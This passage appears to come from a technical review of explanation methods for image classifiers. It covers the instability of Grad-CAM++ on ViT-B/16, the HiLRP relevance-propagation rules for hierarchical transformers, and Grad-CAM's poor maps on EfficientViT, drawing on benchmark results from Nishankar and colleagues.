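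Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing score on each network, then correlated the rankings to measure how well they transfer between networks. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

Much of this disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Recalculating from the published scores without these two methods raises the average correlation to about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 to 0.87. The results suggest that gradient and masking methods rank in roughly the same order across networks, while CAM methods depend much more on the architecture. This may be because CAM methods are the only ones in this comparison that rely on a particular internal grid.

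The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't fully separate the effects of architecture and size. Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a low-compute default for locating objects with transformers, except those with linear attention, which is reasonable for that purpose.

### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

The benchmark also included Max-Sensitivity, which measures how much a little noise in the image changes each map (lower is steadier). Rollout was the steadiest method on ViT-B/16, at 0.090, but its pointing score of 0.64 was barely above chance. A nearly flat map has little room to change, so steadiness alone is a weak reason to prefer a method.

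Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. In a second run on 100 images, its median score on ViT-B/16 was only 2.0, but one image scored 523. Most maps were therefore more stable than the average, while a few changed completely.

The cause is the division in the Grad-CAM++ coefficient, $1/(2 + g_j\sum_i A_i)$, where $g_j$ is the logit's gradient at position j and the sum runs over one channel's activations. If the activations add up to −4, a gradient of 0.49 gives a denominator of 0.04 and a coefficient of 25. If noise raises the gradient to 0.51, the coefficient becomes −25. With a sum of +4, the same change would move the coefficient only from 0.253 to 0.248.

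On ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM++ denominator can't approach zero. The final activations have passed through a ReLU and are never negative, and Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, so every denominator that matters is at least 2. Swin's normalized activations can be negative. But with average pooling, $g_j$ times the sum of a channel's activations equals that channel's contribution to the logit. One of Swin-B's 1,024 channels would have to contribute about −2 on its own to bring the denominator near zero, which is probably rare.

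ViT-B/16 has no such protection. A patch's gradient grows with the class token's attention to it, so one patch can have a large gradient. The formula multiplies that gradient by a sum over all the patches, and if the sum is negative, the denominator can easily cross zero.

Nishankar and colleagues also blame the denominator, but they argue that global attention makes it unstable because many terms with different signs can cancel. Windowed attention would keep the terms local. The derivatives in the formula depend only on the layers after the features that Grad-CAM++ uses, so this explanation could apply to ViT-B/16, where the last attention layer comes after those features. It can't apply in the same way to Swin or MaxViT, where Grad-CAM++ uses the final grid and no attention layer follows.

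The constant maps for MaxViT therefore need another explanation. Grad-CAM++ produced them for 78 of 100 images in the second run. The channels with positive gradients may have had mostly negative activations, so the final ReLU set the whole map to zero.

Plain Grad-CAM's sensitivity on ViT-B/16 also differed between the two runs. It was 1.94 with the *pytorch-grad-cam* library and 0.27 with the researchers' own short program. The researchers attribute the difference to the software and the target layer.

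### One rule for each type of operation

Relevance propagation can fail because of a single missing rule. The published AttnLRP software has attention rules for ViT-B/16, but none for windowed or linear attention. In September 2026, Nishankar and colleagues proposed HiLRP, which sorts the operations of a network into four types instead of deriving new rules for each architecture:

| Operation | Examples | Rule |
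|---|---|---|
| Linear map | convolution, pooling, computing queries and keys | divide relevance by contribution, with extra weight for positive weights |
| Product of two values that depend on the image | attention weights times values | hold the attention weights fixed and give everything to the values |
| Normalization or gate | layer normalization, softmax, the divisor in linear attention | hold the divisor or gate fixed |
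| Rearrangement | cutting a grid into windows, shifting it, joining tokens | move the relevance along with the number |

Patch merging in Swin joins four neighbouring tokens into one long vector, normalizes it and applies a linear map. Suppose the four tokens contribute 3, 2, 1 and 0 to an output with a relevance of 1.2. If these contributions come from positive weights and include no negative terms, the linear rule assigns the tokens 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Holding the normalization's divisor fixed leaves these amounts unchanged, and splitting the vector back into tokens returns each amount to its token's place on the grid.

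Conservation carries over to a chain of steps, so the same rules cover any network built from these operations. Nishankar and colleagues checked small reference versions of seven kinds of attention and found errors of at most about $10^{-11}$. Most of the individual rules come from earlier methods. The useful addition is that a programmer only has to label each part of a new network.

HiLRP's rules do not cover some networks. State-space models pass information between tokens through a recurrence, which would need a fifth rule. MobileViT-v2 normalizes over the whole grid, and holding the grid's average fixed made localization worse without improving conservation. The paper calls MobileViT HiLRP's weakest case, although its table shows a lower pointing score on ViT-B/16 (0.70) than on MobileViT (0.86).

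To show why the extra rules matter, Nishankar and colleagues also applied AttnLRP to hierarchical networks without them, using ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. The totals below are the sum of the pixel scores divided by the logit, so 1 would be exact:

| Network | AttnLRP without the extra rules, pointing | Total | HiLRP, pointing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
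| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

The zeros come from ordinary gradients passing through normalizations. The brightest pixel still fell on the object in at least 80% of images, and on Swin the version with a total of 3.08 did slightly better on this measure than HiLRP. These results are good evidence that localization tests can't detect broken conservation.

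They are weaker evidence for HiLRP's own pixel maps, whose totals also fall well short of 1. HiLRP depends on a hand-chosen value of γ in the γ-rule. On EfficientViT-B2, the total grows sharply as γ approaches zero, so the choice of γ affects the total as well as the map's appearance.

A test against sampled Shapley values is more informative because it doesn't use object locations. The test divided 50 images into segments, estimated each segment's average effect from 64 random orders, and correlated these estimates with the maps. HiLRP and Grad-CAM were almost equal on Swin-T, at 0.528 and 0.515. HiLRP's lead on PVT-v2, at 0.531 against 0.449, was within the noise. HiLRP was clearly ahead on EfficientViT-B2, at 0.417 against 0.077.

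SmoothGrad scored 0.321 on EfficientViT-B2, but with an uncertainty of about ±0.06, HiLRP's lead over it is uncertain. The comparison also omits AttnLRP without the extra rules, which would have shown whether repairing the total makes the map agree better with the effects of removing parts of the image.

### EfficientViT's flat grid

The benchmark and the HiLRP paper share four authors and nearly all of their Grad-CAM results, so neither independently confirms the other. Yet they give conflicting reasons for Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT. The HiLRP paper states that linear attention leaves the network without a final spatial map, but in the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues checked and found a 7 × 7 map, the same size as Swin's.

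The measurement is more convincing, especially since Grad-CAM could not have produced a pointing score without a grid. Grad-CAM can therefore be computed on EfficientViT, but this does not explain why its map is so poor.

In the benchmark, the final grid was unusually flat. Over 20 images, feature strength varied by 0.29 relative to its mean, compared with 0.56 in Swin. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which lets every position take in information from the whole image. But global mixing alone doesn't explain the failure, because ViT-B/16 and MaxViT also mix information globally, and Grad-CAM's pointing scores on them were 0.93 and 1.00.

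The readout may contribute. In the two-cell example, identical cells gave a blank map because the network normalized after pooling. If EfficientViT also normalizes after pooling, a nearly flat grid would leave scores close to zero everywhere, and rescaling would turn small differences into bright spots. This would fit another benchmark result, in which Grad-CAM's maps were more concentrated on EfficientViT-B2 than on Swin (0.75 against 0.46, where higher means more concentrated), even though EfficientViT-B2's grid was flatter.

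Neither paper tests this explanation. One could test it by replacing single cells of the final grid with the grid's average and recording how the logit changes. If the cells with the largest effects lay over the object, Grad-CAM's weighting would be at fault. If they lay over the background, the network would have moved the evidence there before Grad-CAM began, and even a correct map of the final grid would miss the object.
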